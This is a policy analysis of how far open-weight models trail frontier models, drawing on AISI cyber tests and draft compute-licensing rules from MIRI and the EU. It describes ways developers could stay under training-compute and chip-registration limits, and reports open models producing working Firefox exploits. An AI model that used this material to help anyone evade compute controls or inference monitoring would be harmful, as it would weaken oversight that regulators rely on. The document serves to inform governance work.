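The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open and closed models the same cybersecurity tests instead of combining published scores. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model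 almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for such work.

On the short tasks, giving all models more inference compute did not change which closed model each open model matched. AISI normally allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it allowed 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of 96 tasks, the matches stayed the same. In theory, this is expected when open and closed models use the same method equally well.

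But an attempt by an open model can be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at their developers' listed prices. About 45 attempts by DeepSeek would therefore cost as much as one by Opus. AISI didn't compare models at equal cost. Doing so would probably show a smaller gap in tests like these, where the tester can easily see whether an attack worked.

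Open models have since become much more capable without getting noticeably closer to the frontier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests on three newer simulated networks with stronger defences, in which K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

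K3.1 Pro did this even though Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data to limit misuse. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of Moonshot's announcement, the removal lowered its score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81.0%.

Other measurements give lags in the same range, with one exception. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and estimates that open models reach a given task length 4.4 months after closed ones. In Mozilla's fit, the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so at any given time they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as those open models can handle (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models answer questions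 about photographs of half-built furniture.

The exception is *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. It finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily for well-known tests, or the public questions may have got into their training data. The shorter lags may understate how far behind open models are on new problems.

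| Source | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | general index | best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
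| AISI | simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Mozilla | length of task completed | fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | best available | 8–10 months |

An average lag also hides large differences between tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions, it scored only 39.4% without tools, while a closed rival scored 65.8%. On ProgramBench, where a model must recreate a whole program, it scored 31.5% and a closed rival scored 65.0%. In the laboratory experiments, too, open models were weak on broad knowledge and large projects.

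### What open models owe to their own training runs

All these lags are for developers who are free to train new models. According to Epoch AI's estimates, some of them have needed very little compute to stay close to the frontier.

| Model | Release | Open weights? | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
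| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | yes | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | yes | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | yes | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | yes | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came out in the same month as Grok 4 and scored within two points of it, with about a hundredth of the training compute. The error ranges of the two scores overlap, and the estimate of Grok 4's compute could be far off. Still, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would not have kept outsiders far from the frontier in 2025, provided they could keep training new models below it.

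A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have ruled out every open model in the table. The newest leaders are larger. Raschka's model gallery lists Ergo with 55 billion active parameters, about half as many as Kimi K3. By the rule of thumb, Ergo would pass 10²⁴ FLOP after about 3 trillion training tokens and Kimi K3 after about 1.6 trillion, both far fewer than Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used for K3, so it is uncertain whether K3 exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

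Small models have improved through new training as well. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. This is of limited encouragement to an outsider with few chips, because the small models that catch up are usually new ones, trained on more and more data. According to Epoch AI, training data per active parameter in open models has about tripled each year since 2022.

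Some open developers have also used distillation, though it is hard to say how much of their progress this explains. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation for such a small model matching the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its work. If so, outside developers would keep their skill under a ban but lose the training runs on which they use it.

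By Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 in the 29 days after Moonshot released its weights. Normally a new open model soon brings the lag back down. If a licensing regime stopped new large models, the last one's lag would keep growing by one day each day, unless outsiders could improve it as fast as the frontier moved.

### One base model over several months

The most direct way to test whether scaffolds and inference compute could bring an open model close to the frontier would be to freeze its weights and retest it every few months with the best scaffold and inference method available. Its gains could then be compared with the frontier's on the same benchmark. That benchmark would have to stay useful throughout, which is difficult over long periods. SemiAnalysis's 2026 history of open models uses different benchmarks for different eras because no fixed set can track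 models across several years.

Two releases in 2026 come close to this design, but in both cases the developer kept the base model and gave it more post-training. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), Moonshot did not repeat the initial training but greatly increased the compute for post-training, especially for reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. K3.1 Pro launched 99 days after K3 and raised the score on Artificial Analysis's main index from about 44 to 55, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

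Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out in late July, and K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out about 100 days later. Moonshot therefore advanced the same base model by about 131 days of frontier progress (100 + 95 − 64) in about 100 days. It gained about a month on the frontier without a new initial training run.

An excluded developer might not be allowed to do the same. Moonshot has not said how much compute the extra post-training took. If it took a tenth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, a share that DeepSeek exceeded with V3.2, it would come to 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the MIRI team's proposed limit on post-training. The comparison is also imperfect. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* reports that Moonshot removed the cybersecurity data from a middle stage of training as well, so K3.1 Pro is probably not just the finished K3 with extra reinforcement learning.

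Z.ai took the same approach with GLM-5.3, which came out about two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two estimates used methods too different to show a trend, but they give no sign that the extra post-training closed the gap.

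Neither release shows what outsiders could achieve without changing the weights. The experiments on inference and scaffolds do, but most compare one model before and after a single change rather than following it through a year of improvements.

AISI is well placed to run a longer comparison because it keeps its set of 70 short tasks partly to compare new models with old ones. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. Retesting GLM-5.2 every six months with newer scaffolds would show how much of the model's lag outsiders could recover without any training.

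### Outside teams that matched a frontier result

Goemans and colleagues argue that a developer can't foresee everything outsiders will achieve with a finished model, and cite the start-up Poetiq as one example. Such successes are a selected sample, because teams that fail to beat a record often don't publish, and this selection can make luck look like progress. If 100 teams each tried a useless new scaffold on a 120-task benchmark where the model normally solves half the tasks, the highest score would typically be about 11 percentage points too high.

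Poetiq's result is too large to be explained that way. In late 2025, Poetiq built a scaffold around Google's Gemini 3 Pro for the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The model writes a program to solve the puzzle, and the scaffold runs it on the puzzle's worked examples. If the program gets an example wrong, the scaffold returns the error to the model, which tries again. On ARC Prize's hidden puzzles, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% at about $77 per puzzle.

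A small company therefore beat the model's own developer at less than half the cost. But Gemini 3 Pro was a closed frontier model, so the result is weak evidence of what a sub-threshold model can do. The worked examples also gave the system a free and fairly reliable way to check its answers, which most practical tasks don't have.

DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in November 2025, solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done four months earlier. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. For the hardest problems, the model wrote dozens of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to write better proofs, repeating the process for up to 16 rounds. DeepSeek did not publish the cost per problem.

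Its base model was an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training compute is above the MIRI team's limit but below the EU's. DeepSeek had also trained the model to write proofs and find faults in them. An outsider could run the finished model with the same large amount of inference compute, but couldn't have made it from V3.2 by inference alone.

Small models did surprisingly well at recognising software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. The security company AISLE then showed the relevant code to eight other models, including small open ones. All eight recognised the flaw that AISLE treated as Anthropic's main example. One of them, which cost about 11 cents per million tokens, had 3.6 billion active parameters, the same number as gpt-oss-20b, a model under every proposed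 limit.

In AISLE's test, however, the small models were given the relevant piece of code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in large programs. A model that flagged every piece of code as flawed would also pass such a test, so the result means little without the rate of false alarms. Epoch AI also explains that an attacker who finds a flaw must then work out how to exploit it, and that Mythos Preview was a major advance in this second step.

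Epoch AI later tested that step on Mozilla's Firefox browser with an open model, GLM-5.3. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Given such fixes, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI has published no training-compute estimate for GLM-5.3, so it is unclear which limits the model would fall under.

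The published fix helped GLM-5.3 a great deal by showing where the flaw was. Real attackers get the same help whenever a fix becomes public before the update reaches users. They would not need a frontier model for this kind of attack, so a training limit that left GLM-5.3 in circulation would not stop them.

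## What a licensing agreement would count as training, and how it could allow for these gains

Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 improved through further training of an existing base model, whereas Poetiq improved Gemini 3 Pro's results without changing its parameters. The drafters of a licensing agreement would have to decide which of these counts as training. Existing rules offer little guidance on inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, a now-defunct US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them imposes any duty related to inference.

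The most detailed wording comes from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines explain how the Commission applies the AI Act, including to models that other companies modify.

### Where training begins

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, whether by gradient-based methods (which adjust the parameters in small steps to reduce error) or by other forms of search or learning. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Building a scaffold doesn't count, and neither does running a model, however many tokens it generates, because the parameters stay the same.

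A developer could still break the agreement by inventing a better scaffold. The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, and in their notes Scher and colleagues include advances in inference algorithms in that category. Yet their definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model", such as prompting. The agreement's technical body would have to decide how to distinguish a clever prompt from a new inference algorithm. A scaffold for a single purpose, such as diagnosing patients, would probably be legal, because the draft permits research on particular applications.

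The AI Act requires the "provider" of a model to document it and, for the largest models, to assess and reduce its risks. A company that builds a scaffold around someone else's model may become the provider of an AI system, but not of the model. Under the European Commission's test, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below that threshold.

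For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a third of the original compute is about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 30 times the MIRI team's limit on post-training. Taken literally, the one-third test would let a company add 10²⁴ FLOP of training without becoming the model's provider, even though this would take the model's total past the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But the test is only indicative, and the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

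The test is also largely untried. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission could not enforce the rules for these models until August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August.

| Step | MIRI draft | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model for longer | not training | not training |
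| Building a scaffold | not training, but research on inference algorithms may be illegal | not a change to the model |
| Merging | unclear for plain averaging; a search for the best recipe probably counts | the parents' training compute counts towards the merged model's total |
| Fine-tuning on another model's outputs | counts; unclear whether writing the outputs does | counts, as does writing the outputs if they stay private; training the other model does not |
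| Reinforcement learning | counts | counts; training a separate model to score the answers does not |

Neither text fits model merging well. Simply averaging models' weights involves no search or learning, so it probably falls outside Scher and colleagues' definition, but Sakana AI's evolutionary method clearly involves search. The difference hardly matters under a FLOP limit, because even Sakana AI's search took very little compute.

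The Commission instead adds up the compute that went into the weights being merged. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the AI Act's threshold. But most merges combine specialists that share a base model, and the Commission's guidelines don't specify whether to count that base once or once per specialist. If the base is counted once, the total stays close to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

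### How much compute distillation and reasoning training take

Scher and colleagues set their post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP mainly for models that already exist. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. Governments can't realistically stop people from using those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop large modifications to them.

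A small distillation run would use far less compute than the limit allows. Suppose a developer has Kimi K2 write a 10,000-token solution to each of 100,000 problems, then trains a 32-billion-parameter model on the solutions three times. By the usual rules of thumb, writing the billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the training takes about 6 × 10²⁰. The total is less than a hundredth of the post-training limit and well below 10²² FLOP, the level at which a developer would have to report the run. Sixteen H100-class chips could do the training in about half a day at the speed assumed earlier. Sun and colleagues' distillation of DeepSeek-R1 took about three times as much compute and would also be legal without a report.

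Training a large model to reason, however, can exceed the post-training limit. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3's base model further, at about 4 × 10²⁴. The difference is ten times the limit. Both totals are rounded, so the true difference could be much smaller. But even a tenth of V3's total would be 3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times the limit, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for V3.2 exceeded that share.

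The limit would therefore let outsiders copy reasoning from a model that already has it, but would stop them from training a large model to reason, as DeepSeek did with R1. Their progress would depend on finding good models to copy from. R1 and its open successors would remain available, but the licensed project could hide its own model's reasoning from customers.

The totals also depend on whether the rules count the compute a model uses to write answers during training. Suppose a model writes ten answers to each problem and the developer trains it only on the best one. For every token in the chosen answer, the model performs about 20 operations per parameter to write all ten answers and six to train on the best one. A rule that counted only the training step would leave out more than three quarters of the compute.

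When the Commission checks whether a model has reached 10²⁵ FLOP, it counts the compute used to generate private training data, including answers that are discarded. It leaves out compute used to generate data that anyone can access, so a developer could lower its total by publishing the answers. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training, but they don't specify how to treat a developer that generates answers first, saves the good ones and fine-tunes on them later. This could produce much the same result as reinforcement learning, yet the developer could argue that only the fine-tuning counts as training.

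### Whether reasoning training adds ability

Longer reasoning mainly helps models that have had this kind of training. Goemans and colleagues note that extra inference compute did little to improve earlier models. An agreement could slow further training of this kind, but it couldn't remove the ability to benefit from longer reasoning from models people have already downloaded.

How tightly to limit such training depends partly on whether it gives a model new abilities or draws out those the base model already had. If it only draws them out, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts, whereas new abilities should let the trained model solve problems that the base model never does.

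Some evidence suggests that this training draws out abilities a model already has. With 10,000 attempts, Brown and colleagues' Llama model found right answers to nearly all the MATH problems, but voting or a scoring model picked out the right answer for fewer than half of the problems. Training that made those rare right answers common could double the score without adding any problems to the set the model could already solve, though some of the rare successes were probably lucky guesses. The small size of distillation runs suggests the same thing. A student model that learns to reason from a billion tokens, after initial training on trillions, probably had much of the ability already.

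The best evidence that training can add ability comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and its network reached about the level of a human professional even without search. But every game of Go has a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games. Few tasks for language models offer feedback that plentiful and reliable. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's weaker scores on broad knowledge also suggest that such training doesn't supply missing facts.

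The recent post-training gains of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 are inconclusive because their developers didn't report whether the older models could have matched the new ones with thousands of attempts.

An outsider would benefit in either case. If a model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, and a judge that is right 85% of the time checks its answers, fewer than 1% of the answers the judge accepts will be correct. Further training that raised the model's success rate to 50% would raise that share to 85%, even though the model could already solve the problem. A limit on initial training alone would therefore miss a large practical gain.

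### Turning costly answers into training data

The version of Ord's essay that Forethought published describes a second way around training limits, besides heavier use of finished models. A developer can use extra inference compute to produce training data, by letting a model think for a long time or make many attempts, and then train a successor to reach the same answers with much less inference compute. The successor then produces training data for the next model, and so on.

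AlphaGo Zero worked this way. Its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to explore thousands of possible continuations. The network played better with search than alone, so DeepMind trained it to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network then guided a better search. Within 72 hours, the system could win 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days, when the network could learn no more from its own search.

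Ord is unsure whether the same loop would work for language models. The gains might level off quickly, or the loop might need a larger model at each step or years of engineering. Mathematics and programming are the most promising subjects because a program can check many of the answers. In Venkatraman and colleagues' experiment, a small model that repeatedly combined its own answers mostly spread solutions it had already found among those answers. Ord's loop would go further only if training on those solutions also helped the model with problems it had never solved.

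The compute for one round could fit under the proposed limits. Suppose the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier example makes 100 attempts at each of the 100,000 problems, and the developer trains it on one correct answer to each. Generating the attempts takes about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training on the answers takes another 6 × 10²⁰. Even counting both, the round stays below the reporting level of 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft also sets its limits per run and has no clear rule for adding up successive runs on the same model.

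Chips would be a bigger obstacle. If sixteen chips ran at a tenth of their training speed when generating text, they would need about two months to produce the attempts for one round, and AlphaGo Zero's loop went through many rounds.

Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe whether any company runs such a loop, so he looked for conditions that would make one easier, such as cheap inference. For several score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, he found the cheapest model that reached each level at each date and calculated the cost of running the whole set of tests on it. The 73-fold annual fall mentioned earlier is the median of these trends.

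That figure is very uncertain. When he gave more weight to the score levels with the clearest trends, the rate was about 32,000-fold, mainly because OpenAI's expensive o1 distorted one level. Without that level, it was 27-fold. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Training data that cost $1 million to generate would cost about $37,000 a year later at the 27-fold rate, $14,000 at the 73-fold rate and $31 at the 32,000-fold rate.

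The other condition is model size. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more data than DeepMind's Chinchilla rule recommends for getting the best performance from a fixed amount of training compute. Relative to the size the rule recommends, models have shrunk by about half every 15 months. A smaller model takes more compute to train to a given level but less to run, which suits a developer who wants to generate a lot of data.

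It also suits a developer with many paying customers, so neither trend is good evidence that companies are using Ord's loop. Falling prices don't show an equal fall in FLOP either, since they also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that his data weaken Ord's argument about running models for longer, but that the second route remains a real challenge to training limits.

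### Lower limits with a safety margin

A regulator could allow for these gains by setting a lower limit on training compute. If it wanted to keep outsiders below the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and expected inference compute and scaffolds to improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, it would set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP.

No single margin suits every task. By Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, a tenfold margin would roughly cover the gains from most techniques, but not from repeated attempts when answers are easy to check. It could be far too small for formal mathematics and stricter than necessary for work that depends on broad knowledge.

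Better training methods would also reduce the margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, which would use up a tenfold margin in about two years. Inspectors would have to find clusters a third as large each year. This is one of their main reasons for restricting research. The draft lets the head of its technical body change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it.

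The EU has been slower to update its 10²⁵ threshold, which dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the figure, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Ord considers a second, lower limit, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose training helps them use long inference, but worries that it would complicate the rules and make the boundaries less clear. This limit would also apply to most new models, because developers now routinely train them to reason. Counting inference towards the limit would be harder still, since the same model could be legal for a short answer and illegal for a long one.

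Testing could replace some of the guesswork. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of searching for the model's maximum. In a month, an outsider with 16 H100-class chips could run about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP of inference, assuming a tenth of the training speed. That is enough for about a thousand attempts of 50 million tokens each with a model the size of Kimi K2, far more than most evaluators use.

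*The Inference Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also proposes testing models at different inference budgets, arguing that safety tests with a fixed budget go out of date. The AI Security Institute's results support this, since larger budgets raised scores considerably on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The paper also argues more broadly that developers can reach frontier-level capabilities by combining a training run below the threshold with heavy inference. The support for this is weaker, because outsiders have come close to the current frontier mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

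### Registering chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also control the hardware. Governments would have 120 days to place every cluster above the 16-chip limit in a declared facility. Chips would count as a cluster if they were in the same place, linked by fast connections or working together over a network. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the operator described it accurately. If they couldn't rule out banned training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

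This would restrict large-scale inference as well as training. A popular service that used heavy inference for every question would need thousands of chips, all under inspection. But someone who needed only a few answers could stay below the threshold for inspection. The draft also sets no limit on inference at a declared site, so an outsider could run an existing model there at large scale.

Inspectors would mainly have to distinguish training from inference. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could confine a facility to inference. This works less well for reinforcement learning, because much of the work is generating answers, which is ordinary inference. In the 100-attempt example, generating the answers takes about eleven times as much compute as learning from them. A developer could generate the answers at a declared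 site, where an inspector might see only a model solving many mathematics problems, and then train on them for half a day with 16 unregistered chips.

Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their limit of 16 chips is well within that range. They chose it partly because few private individuals own that many chips, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists.

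Checking what a model does during inference would be harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. Scher and colleagues judged inference checks less urgent because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up dangerous AI research much. Much stronger models have come out since, so a new agreement couldn't rely on that judgement.

### Overseeing systems, companies and cloud services

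Goemans and colleagues call improvements that don't come from the base model "non-model gains" and propose four kinds of oversight to deal with them:

- **Systems:** A company whose product is much more capable than the model inside it would test the product and add safeguards, as model developers do.
- **Companies:** Regulators would set standards for the organisation itself, such as an extra review before it releases a model with extended reasoning. Stricter versions would require a licence.
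- **Agents:** Operators would limit what AI agents can access, give each one an identity and set rules for how agents deal with each other.
- **Cloud services:** Providers would check who their customers are and watch for signs of misuse or unusual surges in inference.

All four work best when regulators can find a responsible company. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for companies do little about open-weight models or scattered development, and a cloud provider can't watch a developer who owns the chips. *The Inference Gap* proposes recording a model's reasoning in regulated uses, but an outsider running an open model could turn the recording off. Chip registration would help with larger operations by bringing them into facilities that inspectors can visit.

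Monitoring inference also intrudes more on privacy than monitoring training. Ansari points out that a regulator who checks individual requests learns what people ask, which a check on a training run wouldn't reveal. Goemans and colleagues note that critics consider identity checks by cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules. Monitoring customers who rent chips and run their own models might need better confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while a chip processes it. Watching for surges in compute is less intrusive, but surges may not stand out if heavy inference becomes normal. Goemans and colleagues suggest that providers inspect records only when a surge coincides with a warning about dangerous content, unless a verified customer has a legitimate reason for the work.

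Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. The basic technology for 15 is already in commercial use, but Ansari rated none as adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, although controls on the surrounding platform may survive. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Even so, the ratings suggest this kind of oversight would be weakest against the governments most likely to reject a joint project.

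Critics object that the base model is still the main limit on what scaffolds and inference compute can achieve. Well-known successes such as Google's Big Sleep, an agent that found a previously unknown software flaw, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available systems improve, more people can cause harm, even if frontier developers still have the best ones. They want to add to the oversight of models, not replace it.

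The objection is persuasive if the aim is to protect the licensed project's lead, since the project can apply the same methods to a stronger model. For misuse, the reply is more persuasive, because an attacker needs only enough capability for the attack. GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox without being the best model available. For such cases, Goemans and colleagues also recommend defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as having DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. For Firefox, the equivalent would be delivering security updates before attackers can study the published fix.
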